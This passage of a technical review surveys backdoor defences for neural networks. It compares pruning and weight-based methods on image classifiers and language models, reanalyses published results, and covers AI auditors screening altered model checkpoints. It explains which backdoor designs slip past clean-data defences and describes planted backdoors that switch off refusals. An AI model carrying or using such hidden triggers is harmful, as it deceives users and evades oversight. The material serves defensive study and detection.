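| Neuron weight change | missed | missed |
| MNP | deleted | has unusually large weights, but kept |
| UNIT | ceiling of zero disables it | backdoor still works |

Like fine-tuning, RNP and neuron weight change miss h2 because clean inputs give it no gradient. Its weights don't move and its multiplier stays at 1, so both methods classify h2 as a neuron to keep. In a deep network, damage to earlier layers might activate such a neuron, but in this network h2 receives the input directly.

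MNP finds h2 easily because its input weights have size 2, compared with 1 for h1, and deleting it doesn't affect clean error, so the weight penalty lowers its mask. The mask of the harmless neuron h3 falls too, which doesn't reduce clean accuracy. UNIT sets the ceilings of h2 and h3 to zero because their activations on clean inputs have an average and standard deviation of zero. This has the same effect as deleting them.

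The shared versions are harder to detect because x2 is 0 on all clean inputs, so ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2) both output x1, exactly as h1 does in an honest network. Every activation is the same, and so is the neuron's response to scaling. The weight on x2 gets no gradient, so unlearning the clean task doesn't change it. Recording what the neurons do on clean inputs therefore can't reveal this backdoor, and a method has to examine the weights or try other inputs.

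MNP examines the weights. In both shared versions, the size of h1's input weights is about 1.41 instead of 1. But deleting h1 would cut clean accuracy to 50%, so MNP would keep it. ABS tries other inputs. If the trigger raises h1's activation, the search can find that x2 = 1 sends every input to class A. If the trigger lowers h1's activation, the stimulation test would have to try lower activations as well as higher ones.

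UNIT's ceilings don't stop either version of the backdoor. When the trigger raises h1's output, h1 outputs at least 1 on every triggered input, and any output above 0.5 means class A. A ceiling below 0.5 would stop the backdoor, but the network would never predict class A. When the trigger suppresses h1, its output never reaches the ceiling. UNIT can repair a shared neuron only if the trigger has to push it above its normal range to change the prediction. That may be common in large networks, where one neuron's normal output rarely decides the prediction alone.

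Real backdoor neurons seem to fall between these extremes, since otherwise ANP and RNP would fail far more often. But some attacks come close to the shared case. Cheng and colleagues ran RNP against a backdoor triggered by a faint reflection. As they deleted more neurons, attack success and clean accuracy fell together, so no cutoff removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of accuracy. UNIT reduced the same backdoor's success rate from 99.33% to 6.63%, while accuracy fell from 93.29% to 91.44%.

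### The same defence in different hands

All of these papers report that their own method beats most of its rivals, but results for the rivals differ sharply from paper to paper. The table shows five papers' results for the blended-image backdoor on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives attack success after the defence, followed by clean accuracy.

| Tested by | Clean images | Fine-pruning | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
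| Wu and Wang | 500 | 65.4%, 92.4% | 0.5%, 93.4% | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | 500 | 68.2%, 85.2% | 0.5%, 92.3% | 0.3%, 92.6% |
| *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* | 500 | 76.4%, 83.3% | 0.9%, 90.8% | 1.3%, 91.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,500 | 2.0%, 91.5% | 16.8%, 91.0% | not tested |
| Lin and colleagues | 2,500 | 99.3%, 93.2% | 84.9%, 93.0% | 79.7%, 88.8% |

The two papers with the most clean data report the worst results for ANP, so a shortage of data can't explain the differences. The networks and attack details varied somewhat between papers, and the choice of settings probably mattered too. Li and colleagues tuned the rival defences to perform best on different attacks, as did the magnitude paper, while Lin and colleagues used BackdoorBench's recommended settings.

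A real defender can't measure attack success, so their position is closer to that of Lin and colleagues. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the method against a known backdoor, then using the same settings on the suspect network. In their tests, the value of α that suited the small-patch attack also worked for the blended-image attack. But one set of recommended settings can still fail badly on a different network, as the 84.9% in the table shows.

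On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, Lin and colleagues found that RNP lowered average attack success from 99.19% to 0.02% but also cut clean accuracy from 56.22% to 32.24%. ANP kept accuracy at 52.92% but left attack success at 40.21%. Their own defence beat ANP on both measures, with 1.01% attack success and 53.83% accuracy, but no independent group ran the comparison.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the methods pick the right neurons, using trigger-activated change as the correct answer. They found that neuron weight change matched it better than the measures behind fine-pruning, ANP and RNP did. This fits the poor matches that Iwahana and colleagues reported for existing methods.

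## Does the pattern hold in language models?

The pattern holds only partly in language models. In the most direct test so far, pruning the least active neurons cleared the backdoor in about a third of 24 backdoored models that describe images or answer questions about them. Another method disabled backdoors in chat models by weakening roughly 0.1% of the neurons, but deleting the same neurons left the models almost unable to write working code.

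### What changes in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists in two steps. Attention heads first move information between tokens. Then a feed-forward network, or MLP, which contains the neurons, processes each token separately.

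In most recent models the MLP is gated. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, write its output as

output = (φ(x W_gate) ⊙ (x W_in)) W_out

Here x is the list of numbers representing one token, W_gate, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, φ is an activation function such as SiLU, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of x, passes one through φ to get a gate, and multiplies the other by that gate.

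Smooth activation functions seldom output exactly zero, and a gated neuron can have a sizeable output even when its gate is nearly closed. For example, a SiLU-gated neuron with a gate sum of −5 and a second sum of 20 outputs about −0.67. Neurons in language models also have a separate activation for every token, so a neuron that responds to one rare word will look inactive on almost any collection of text. The low-effect meaning of "dormant" is therefore the easiest of the three to apply to language models.

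In a transformer, each layer also adds its output to the token's list of numbers instead of replacing it, so information can bypass any given layer. No single layer of neurons is therefore a bottleneck like the last convolutional layer that fine-pruning targeted in 2018.

The backdoor behaviour also differs, since it may be a whole answer or an action by a system that can use tools. Researchers therefore often need a second model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Instead of clean accuracy, they measure general ability with tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programming problems). None of the four studies below tested a backdoor that makes a model take actions.

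### Which studies tested dormancy?

Three other studies pruned backdoored models. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of choosing attention heads to delete. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored chat models and pruned them in five ways. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with fine-pruning and other older defences.

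| Study | What the defence removed or weakened | How it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Chapagain and colleagues | attention heads | gradient, variance or uncertainty on clean data, or at random |
| Hughes and colleagues | attention heads, MLP layers or single weights | weight size or at random for single weights; no stated rule for heads and layers |
| Li and colleagues | neurons | change in activation when a trigger is present |
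| Yang and colleagues | neurons | average activation on clean data (fine-pruning), sensitivity to small changes, or weight size |

Only the fine-pruning runs in the last row ranked neurons by their activity on clean data, so only they test the 2017 and 2018 finding directly. The other results bear on the broader question of whether a backdoor occupies a small, dispensable part of the model.

### Pruning by activity on clean data

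Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which take an image and a question and reply in text. An encoder turns the image into numbers, a small adapter converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The attacker fine-tuned only the adapter, on 3,000 examples of which 10% to 30% were poisoned. A trigger in the image then made the model write a fixed sentence, either alone or inserted into its normal answer. The language model's weights did not change, so the experiment tests dormancy only in the adapter.

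For fine-pruning, the researchers ranked the adapter's neurons by average activation on clean data. They deleted the largest share, between 10% and 95%, that kept clean performance within 2.5% of its original level, and then fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples. Each table cell gives attack success after fine-tuning alone, then after fine-pruning. Without a defence, attack success was between 82% and 100%.

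| Backdoor | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen, captions | Qwen, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 98%, 1% | 99%, 4% | 59%, 97% | 7%, 94% |
| Blended picture | 93%, 87% | 98%, 98% | 19%, 55% | 0%, 63% |
| Image warping (WaNet) | 96%, 52% | 88%, 22% | 5%, 1% | 0%, 55% |
| Different hidden signal in each image | 84%, 17% | 94%, 89% | 37%, 16% | 0%, 0% |
| Patch, sentence inserted into answer (TrojVLM) | 96%, 4% | 99%, 70% | 96%, 70% | 0%, 100% |
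| Patch, sentence inserted into answer (VLOOD) | 28%, 1% | 96%, 0% | 91%, 23% | 94%, 0% |

Fine-pruning brought attack success below 5% in 8 of the 24 tests and left it above 50% in 12.

In LLaVA, fine-pruning did better than fine-tuning alone in all 12 tests, sometimes by more than 90 points. Both defences used the same fine-tuning settings, so the difference comes from deleting neurons first. This is the best evidence in the four studies that the old pattern can hold in a newer kind of model. But Yang and colleagues did not report how many neurons they deleted, and they did not try deleting the same number at random. If they deleted close to 95%, almost any ranking might have weakened the backdoor. They also don't mention taking absolute values, without which a ranking from the lowest average upwards puts strongly negative neurons ahead of silent ones.

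The Qwen results are harder to interpret. On questions, fine-tuning alone cut the success rate of five of the six backdoors to 7% or less, but it also cut the model's score on clean questions from about 84% to between 9% and 65%. A model this damaged may fail to write the attacker's sentence only because it no longer writes sensible answers. After fine-pruning, the clean score stayed at 84% or above, and four of the six backdoors still worked more than half the time. It is unclear why the same fine-tuning did so much less damage after pruning.

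Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which had removed most backdoors from small image networks, left every Qwen backdoor working on at least about 95% of triggered images. On captions, Qwen's attack success was the same before and after the defence for all six backdoors, so the defence had probably changed very little. The perturbation size was 0.012, compared with 0.4 in Wu and Wang's original tests, and Qwen got only 128 clean examples, so the failure may be due more to the settings than to the method. A third defence, channel Lipschitz pruning, needs no data because it deletes channels with unusually large weights. Attack success afterwards ranged from 1% to 94% in LLaVA and was at least 93% in Qwen.

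### Heads that seem not to matter

Chapagain and colleagues used BERT, an older language model that doesn't hold a conversation, to label sentences as positive or negative, so the backdoor still produced a class label. The trigger was either an unusual sentence structure or a style imitating the Bible or poetry, and it made the model label negative sentences as positive.

Their main method measured the gradient of the error on clean data with respect to each head's weights, deleted the heads with the smallest gradients until accuracy fell below 85%, and then fine-tuned the remaining model. A small gradient suggests that a head matters little for the clean task, which is close to the low-effect sense of dormancy, but the head may still be active.

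| Defence | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Deleting heads with small gradients | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Deleting heads by reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| Deleting heads at random, several models combined | 37.5% | 32.3% |

The figures are the share of negative sentences that the model labelled positive. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 93% throughout. Pruning worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the best pruning method beat a higher learning rate by only 1.6 points on one trigger and 0.1 on the other. The higher-learning-rate results varied by nearly 4 points between runs, so these gaps could easily be chance. Random deletion also did about as well as two of the ranked methods on the first trigger. Some of the remaining errors may have nothing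 to do with the backdoor, since a sentence rewritten as scripture is harder to classify, but there was no backdoor-free model to check this against.

Li and colleagues later tried the gradient method on five chat models with backdoors that switch off refusals. It cut average attack success from 65% to 31%, but the share of programming problems solved fell from 49% to 12% in Llama 3.1 and from 81% to 25% in Qwen3. The researchers had rebuilt the method's training data from a set of harmful requests. If the method also ranked attention heads on that data, a head that does little there might still be essential for writing code.

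### Refusals and tone

Hughes and colleagues tested whether backdoors are more localised than general ability. They reasoned that a model learns general skills from a huge range of text and stores them redundantly, whereas a backdoor comes from a brief, narrow round of fine-tuning and may occupy only a small circuit. If so, pruning should destroy the backdoor before it destroys general ability.

They pruned models ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, removing 10%, 50% or 90% each time. One group of backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Another made its answers extremely negative in tone. At 50%, the results were:

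| Backdoor and pruning method | Attack success, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, attention heads | 21%, 10% | about 0.58, 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal, MLP layers | 21%, 7% | about 0.58, 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal, single weights across the model | 21%, 2% | about 0.58, 0.30 |
| Tone, attention heads or MLP layers | 46%, 26% | 0.58, 0.44 |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the refusal backdoor was easier to remove than general ability, but that the tone backdoor was at least as spread out as that ability.

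The gap for refusals is narrower than it looks, because guessing on MMLU's four-option questions scores 0.25. Measured from that baseline, a fall from 0.58 to 0.44 leaves the model with about 58% of its ability. The refusal backdoor kept 48% of its success when heads were missing and 33% when MLP layers were missing. Pruning single weights hardly separated the two, leaving about 15% of the ability and 10% of the attack success.

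The starting rate of 21% is also a problem because it averages over many models, including some in which the backdoor barely worked. Without any trigger, the models with the strongest refusal backdoor at each of the six sizes complied with between 0% and 45% of harmful requests. Part of the fall from 21% to 7% may therefore come from pruning reducing this ordinary compliance. Pruning can also lower the rate by making a model less capable, because the judge counts an attack as successful only if the answer carries out the harmful request.

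The tone judge only checks for strong negativity, which is a much easier criterion to meet. After 90% of the model was pruned, attack success for tone rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU fell to 0.24, the level of guessing. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as a backdoor that persists and sometimes grows stronger. But a model that can no longer answer questions may produce broken text that the judge marks as negative. The paper doesn't report how often the pruned models gave negative answers without the trigger, which would settle the question.

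Another experiment in *ToxScreen* suggests that tone backdoors are easier to separate from clean activity than refusal backdoors, the opposite of what pruning suggested. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoors with a penalty for changing the model's internal activations on clean inputs. Tone backdoors still worked, with about 68% success on triggered inputs and 3% on clean ones, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that training had ruined. Refusal backdoors mostly failed, reaching 9% compared with 39% without the penalty. If refusal backdoors relied on neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, the penalty should not have hindered them. The clean examples included harmful requests that the model was supposed to refuse, so switching off refusals probably requires changing parts of the model that are active on those requests.

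### A tenth of a percent of the neurons

DeCNIP, a defence by Li and colleagues, gets much better results than either of these, but it doesn't rely on dormancy. It first searches for strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. Then it compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests containing such a string with its average on ordinary prompts, including harmful requests without the string. Neurons whose two averages differ sharply are called "backdoor critical neurons", and the defence multiplies their weights by a small factor.

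With A_normal and A_trig for the two averages, a neuron qualifies if both are positive and

A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

where η is between 1 and 1.5 and λ between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model. In two of the three weight matrices, a neuron also qualifies if its average changes sign and the change exceeds η. With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, a neuron that averages 4 on ordinary prompts and 5.1 on triggered ones is critical, though nobody would call it dormant.

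The rule can even overlook a classic dormant neuron. It selects neurons by their gate only if the gate's average is positive in both cases. A gate that opens only for the trigger has a negative average on ordinary text, so it doesn't qualify. The defence would catch such a neuron only if its other weighted sum also changed.

DeCNIP weakened 0.04% to 0.13% of the neurons. Across five chat models and four backdoors, attack success with the original triggers fell from 65.2% to 2.5% on average. Scores on everyday questions fell by at most about 1.5 points, so the models had not started refusing everything. The search often returned garbled strings with little relation to the planted trigger, and Hughes and colleagues found that similar searches tend to find strings that break a model's safety training in general. Some of the weakened neurons may therefore belong to the model's ordinary refusal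 mechanism.

Li and colleagues also varied how much of the weights they kept, and their results for one of the four backdoors show what else these neurons do. Each cell gives attack success, then the share of programming problems solved.

| Share of weight kept | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.5%, 48.9% | 78.5%, 81.0% | 26.5%, 60.4% |
| 50% | 15.3%, 48.8% | 68.5%, 80.2% | 15.0%, 59.2% |
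| 10% | 1.0%, 47.9% | 4.7%, 79.3% | 4.8%, 57.4% |
| 1% | 0.3%, 4.5% | 2.4%, 1.3% | 4.7%, 12.7% |
| 0% | 0.1%, 0.5% | 0.4%, 0.9% | 4.2%, 1.6% |

When these neurons are scaled to 10% of their normal strength, the backdoor nearly disappears and coding ability barely changes. (The paper's list of settings gives 1%, but its main results match the 10% row.) At 0%, which is ordinary pruning, coding ability collapses. As a group, then, these neurons are active and important for ordinary coding. The models can still code about as well with them at a tenth of their strength, but the backdoor needs them closer to full strength.

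The experiment can't establish that the backdoor is as localised as the percentage suggests. DeCNIP treats each entry in the MLP's output vector as a neuron, but every neuron in the usual sense in that layer contributes to each entry. Deleting one entry therefore affects far more of the model than deleting one ordinary neuron, which may explain part of the collapse. The experiment also lacked a control that weakened an equally small random set of neurons.

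### Few neurons or few directions?

A backdoor can be spread across many neurons and still be simple to describe. Suppose a trigger raises the activations of 1,000 neurons by 0.01 each, and a later layer adds them up. Deleting one neuron removes a thousandth of the response. But the trigger always raises the same combination of neurons, called a direction, so subtracting that combination removes the whole response.

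Yang and colleagues looked for backdoors in this form. They subtracted the adapter's original public weights from the suspect weights, which leaves the change ΔW that fine-tuning made. They then broke ΔW down into its main directions and compared these with the directions from a brief round of fine-tuning on clean data. Most matched closely, with angles under 30°, while at least one was nearly at right angles to anything in the clean version. Their defence removes the mismatched directions:

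W_new = W_suspect − ΔW D Dᵀ

where the columns of D are the directions to remove. This brought attack success to 0% in all 24 tests with 64 clean examples. Clean scores mostly held up, although one question-answering score fell by 8.8 points.

They also ran the control missing from the neuron studies. On LLaVA captions, the defence removed three to seven of the ten main directions, depending on the backdoor. Removing the same number at random left average attack success between 37% and 71%, so it mattered which directions they removed. When they kept only the mismatched directions and discarded the rest of the change, the backdoor mostly stopped working, which means it also relied on directions it shared with the ordinary task.

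Fine-pruning left at least 93% of the size of the mismatched directions in place, measured by the squares of the weights. This suggests that it did not remove the underlying change, despite the low attack success rates in the LLaVA table. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the fine-pruned models on poisoned data again, about 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate. They did not run this test on a model without a previous backdoor, so it is unknown how many examples a new attack would have needed.

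The method needs trustworthy weights from before the attack, which many auditors cannot get. It therefore can't help if the attacker poisoned the original training text.

### What separates the backdoors that pruning removes?

The pattern may depend on which behaviour the backdoor triggers, but only the refusal and tone results compare different behaviours, and they have the problems described above. All four backdoors in the DeCNIP tests switch off refusals, so the tests can't show whether the method would work on a backdoor that changes tone or inserts a false claim.

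How the attacker trained the backdoor seems to matter in some cases. TrojVLM and VLOOD both use a patch in the image and insert the same sentence into an otherwise normal answer. They differ mainly in the extra training terms that protect ordinary behaviour. After fine-pruning, TrojVLM still worked on between 4% and 100% of triggered images, but VLOOD on at most 23%. This difference may come from the amount of poisoning rather than from VLOOD's training pushing the backdoor into neurons that clean images don't use. In three of the four comparisons, VLOOD had twice the share of poisoned examples, and in small image networks heavy poisoning can make a backdoor easier to remove. In the fourth, where the shares were equal, fine-pruning removed both backdoors.

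Whether a backdoor was fine-tuned into a model or inserted by editing the weights directly mattered less than one might expect. Li and colleagues tested two backdoors of each kind. DeCNIP reduced average attack success to 1.4% and 3.3% for the edited backdoors, and to 1.6% and 3.8% for the fine-tuned ones. A general-purpose pruning method, designed to make models more efficient, left between a third and a half of the original attack success in every case. It worked best on one of the edited backdoors, but no better on the other than on the fine-tuned pair.

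The part of the model that the attacker changed could also explain some of the results. LLaVA's adapter is a single small network between the image encoder and the language model, so all image information passes through it, as it did through the last convolutional layer in 2018. Qwen's adapter feeds image information into several layers of the language model, which gives a backdoor more than one route. Fine-pruning left average attack success at 37% in LLaVA and 48% in Qwen. It nearly removed the small-patch backdoor from LLaVA but barely weakened it in Qwen. However, the two models differ in many other ways. Yang and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning all 7 billion parameters of LLaVA, but they tested only their own method on those models, so nobody has yet shown whether pruning by clean activity works when the backdoor can be anywhere in the language model.

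## Can the weights alone reveal a backdoor neuron?

The weights alone sometimes reveal a backdoor neuron. In small image networks, deleting the few channels with unusually large weights removed most backdoors and required no data. In language models, Microsoft researchers identified most of the checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that they had altered, but their best detector also flagged about one in ten unaltered ones.

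Activations on clean inputs don't show what a dormant neuron responds to, but its weights can still be inspected. In the three-neuron network, the trigger neuron h2 has input weights of 0 and 2, while the harmless h3 has 1 and −1. A neuron that handles both the trigger and the ordinary task also has different weights from one that handles only the ordinary task, since ReLU(x1 + x2) has a weight of 1 on x2 and ReLU(x1) has 0.

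An auditor needs something to compare a weight with, because a value of 2, for example, doesn't show on its own whether the weight belongs to a backdoor. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* compares the size of a neuron's weights with the neuron's usefulness on clean images. Without clean inputs, an auditor can compare a neuron with others in its layer, or a whole model with other models or an earlier copy of itself.

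### Channel Lipschitz Pruning

A small trigger can completely change a network's answer, so a channel that detects the trigger should react strongly to a small change in the input. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, turned this idea into a defence. They measure a channel's sensitivity by its Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number L such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

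‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here F(x) is the channel's output, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). If L is 5, the output can change by at most five times as much as the input.

The exact constant is hard to compute in a deep network, so Zheng and colleagues use an upper bound. For channel k in layer l, the bound is

‖w_k‖ · σ(W_1) · σ(W_2) · … · σ(W_(l−1))

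where w_k holds the channel's own input weights and W_i holds all the weights of an earlier layer i. The spectral norm σ(W) is the largest factor by which multiplying by W can lengthen a list of numbers. The ReLU adds no factor because it never enlarges a difference.

All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so the defender can ignore those and compare the channels' own weights. For a convolutional channel, Zheng and colleagues arrange these weights in a small matrix and take its spectral norm, which is quicker than the exact calculation. They also fold the scaling from batch normalisation into the weights. The method then deletes every channel in the layer whose value exceeds

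μ + u · s

where μ is the layer's mean, s is its standard deviation, and u is a number the defender chooses. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet.

One experiment tested whether large weights go with backdoor behaviour by planting a small-patch backdoor in a ResNet-18 and measuring each channel's trigger-activated change. Most channels with extreme changes also had unusually high weight-based bounds. The measure ignored the direction of the change, so channels that the trigger suppressed counted too. The experiment covered only one attack, and only the pruning results test whether the link holds for others.

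The three-neuron network is too small for this method, because none of three numbers can lie more than about 1.4 standard deviations above their mean. Suppose its layer also contained 97 neurons with input weights of size 1 and no effect on the score. With u = 3, the cutoff would be about 1.34. The input weights of h2 have size 2 and those of h3 have size 1.41, so the method would delete both, which would remove the backdoor without changing any clean answer. With u = 5, the cutoff would be about 1.55, and the method would delete only h2.

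This works well because h2 serves only the backdoor. In the version of the network where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) serves both the trigger and the ordinary task, the method would delete h1 at u = 3 and reduce clean accuracy to chance. The defender would get no warning of this because the calculation uses no clean data.

The size of a ReLU neuron's input weights also doesn't determine its influence. If we rewrite h2 as ReLU(x2 − 0.5) and double its outgoing weight from −10 to −20, the network computes the same function. But h2's input weights now have size 1, so the method would keep the neuron.

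### Results without data

Zheng and colleagues tested seven attacks on each of two datasets, using ResNet-18. The rival defences had 500 clean images on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on Tiny ImageNet. Each cell gives average attack success, then clean accuracy.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7%, 94.0% | 97.5%, 63.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 39.3%, 90.8% | 47.2%, 59.0% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 18.2%, 92.5% | 17.6%, 60.9% |
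| Channel Lipschitz Pruning | 2.8%, 93.4% | 1.9%, 62.4% |

The most resistant backdoor used a different trigger for each image and still worked on 9.9% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 8.7% on Tiny ImageNet. Channel Lipschitz Pruning took under 3 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the other defences took 12 to 26 seconds on a graphics card.

The pruning method also worked under light poisoning, which had weakened several of the defences that use clean data. When the attacker poisoned only 1% of the training images, attack success after pruning stayed below 4% for four of the five attacks tested and was about 10% for the clean-label attack.

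The figures for the rival defences are less trustworthy. On CIFAR-10, the paper's results for Adversarial Neuron Pruning and NAD (fine-tuning with a teacher network) are identical to two decimal places for three of the seven attacks, probably because of a copying error. Zheng and colleagues also call fine-pruning the best defence against the clean-label attack, although in their table that attack still works on 93% of triggered images after fine-pruning.

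The calculation needs no data, but choosing u is harder. The best value for the VGG-16 network design was about 9, which did not work on other designs. Zheng and colleagues recommend a value between 3 and 4. A defender with no data can't measure attack success or clean accuracy, so they can't tell whether their network is an exception.

The method also deletes channels from networks without a backdoor, because its cutoff is relative to each layer. If weight sizes followed a bell curve, about 6 of the roughly 4,800 channels in a clean ResNet-18 would exceed the cutoff at u = 3, so finding channels above the cutoff is not evidence of a backdoor. At u = 3, the method can never delete more than a tenth of a layer, because at most a tenth of any set of numbers can lie more than three standard deviations above its mean. Liu and colleagues had to delete far more than that in 2018.

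Channel Lipschitz Pruning did much worse on the vision-language models described in the previous section, especially Qwen. Another result from Yang and colleagues may explain why. In LLaVA, the main directions of weight change had nearly identical sizes after backdoored and clean fine-tuning. The backdoor affected the direction of the changes much more than their size, so a method that searches for unusually large weights would find little in such a model.

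### Detectors that label whole models

If backdoored and clean networks differ in some consistent way, a classifier could learn the difference from examples. Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, tried this with a method that has four steps:

1. Compress the weights of each layer to 2,000 numbers by random projection, which multiplies them by random values and adds up the results. Networks with layers of different sizes then become comparable.
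2. Reduce the layers of each network to a few combinations that keep 90% of the variation.
3. Apply independent vector analysis, a factorisation that splits each network's numbers into statistically independent patterns while using the links between networks.
4. Train a classifier on these patterns to label each network as clean or backdoored.

They trained 450 small networks on handwritten digits, half with a backdoor that made them read a 0 with a white patch as a 9. They trained the classifier on 400 of these networks and tested it on the other 50. They also used object detectors from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, with 144 models for training and 144 for testing.

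The best classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 0.91 on the digit networks and 0.89 on the object detectors. This score is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The best competing method on the digit networks scored 0.85, but with 50 test networks the margins of error overlap.

All the backdoored digit networks had the same design, trigger and target, so the classifier could have learned to recognise only that backdoor. The object detectors provide a better test because they include two designs and several kinds of attack.

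This method can't identify a backdoor neuron even when its label is right. Its first step, random projection, mixes the weights of a whole layer together, which removes the information about which neuron each weight came from.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to language models in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They examined LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that users train and share without changing the original model. They summarised each adapter in 20 numbers and trained a classifier on those numbers. The classifier labelled every unseen adapter correctly across three families of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

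Those results may not carry over to larger models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a study in which the ROC-AUC of such detectors fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter one. Khilar also cites TrojAI's own conclusion that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets and gets much worse on large, complex ones. Each classifier also needs many labelled examples. Khilar reports that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each model family.

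### Altered neurons in language models

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested detection on much larger models in *Lazare, veni foras*. They showed that an attacker can alter a few low-effect neurons in released language models to carry a triggered behaviour, with little change on clean inputs. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

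The detection tests used 114 altered checkpoints and 103 unaltered ones. The altered checkpoints came from three base models with 8, 27 and 31 billion parameters. The unaltered ones were public releases, including the three base models. The detectors had no reference model (an original copy of the weights) to compare with.

Zeng and colleagues first asked two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the checkpoints one at a time. The auditors had no information about the trigger, the behaviour or the location of any change, and had two hours per checkpoint to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". They could run the model as well as inspect its weights, so this was not strictly a test of the weights alone.

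| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged altered | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 altered | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unaltered | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 altered | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unaltered | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

The last column includes four audits that failed to finish.

Astra flagged more altered checkpoints than Opus 5.5 and fewer unaltered ones (one, against two for Opus 5.5). But it never judged any checkpoint clean, so it gave users almost no help in deciding which models were safe to install. A user who accepted every checkpoint Astra gave no verdict on would have installed 31 altered ones, and a user who rejected them all would have turned away 102 of the 103 unaltered ones.

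Opus 5.5 did give definite verdicts, but 47 of the 143 checkpoints it judged clean, about a third, had been altered. That share would be much lower in ordinary use, where altered checkpoints are presumably rare. Each auditor examined each checkpoint only once, so the test doesn't show whether a second attempt would have given the same answer.

Zeng and colleagues then built a simpler detector that uses only the weights. It calculates five numbers for each checkpoint and combines them using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability.

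Two of the five features came from studying how the AI auditors had found the changes. Both measure how unusual the sizes of a gated neuron's three sets of weights are for its layer. One adds the logarithms of the three sizes, so doubling one set of weights and halving another doesn't change the result. This avoids the problem with h2 above, whose input weights could shrink while its outgoing weight grew. Each checkpoint gets the score of its most unusual neuron, so the detector points to a particular neuron, although the published results count whole checkpoints.

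The other three features come from the researchers' knowledge of how they had altered the models. They trained the classifier on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the remaining 66, 35 altered and 31 unaltered.

| Features | Altered checkpoints caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the AI auditors | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| Three from knowledge of the alteration | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

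The detector flagged almost a third of the unaltered checkpoints when it used only the first two features, so neurons with unusual weight sizes must be common in ordinary language models. The false alarm rate fell to 9.7% only when the detector also used features designed for this alteration. A defender facing an unknown alteration wouldn't have those features.

### How many alarms would be real?

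Slightly more than half of the checkpoints in these tests were altered. In practice the share is probably much smaller, which changes what an alarm means. If p is the share of altered checkpoints, the share of alarms that are real is

(p · caught) / (p · caught + (1 − p) · false alarms)

Suppose 1 checkpoint in 1,000 is altered, and someone scans 100,000 checkpoints with the five-feature classifier. It would catch about 91 of the 100 altered checkpoints but also flag about 9,670 of the 99,900 unaltered ones. Only 91 of the roughly 9,760 alarms, or about 0.9%, would be real.

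Passing the scan would be more informative. Of the roughly 90,240 checkpoints that passed, about 9 would be altered, so passing would lower a checkpoint's chance of being altered from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,500. A "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 would lower it only to about 1 in 2,300.

The rate of 1 altered checkpoint in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows the true rate. An auditor with reason to think that 1 checkpoint in 10 was altered could expect about half of the alarms to be real.

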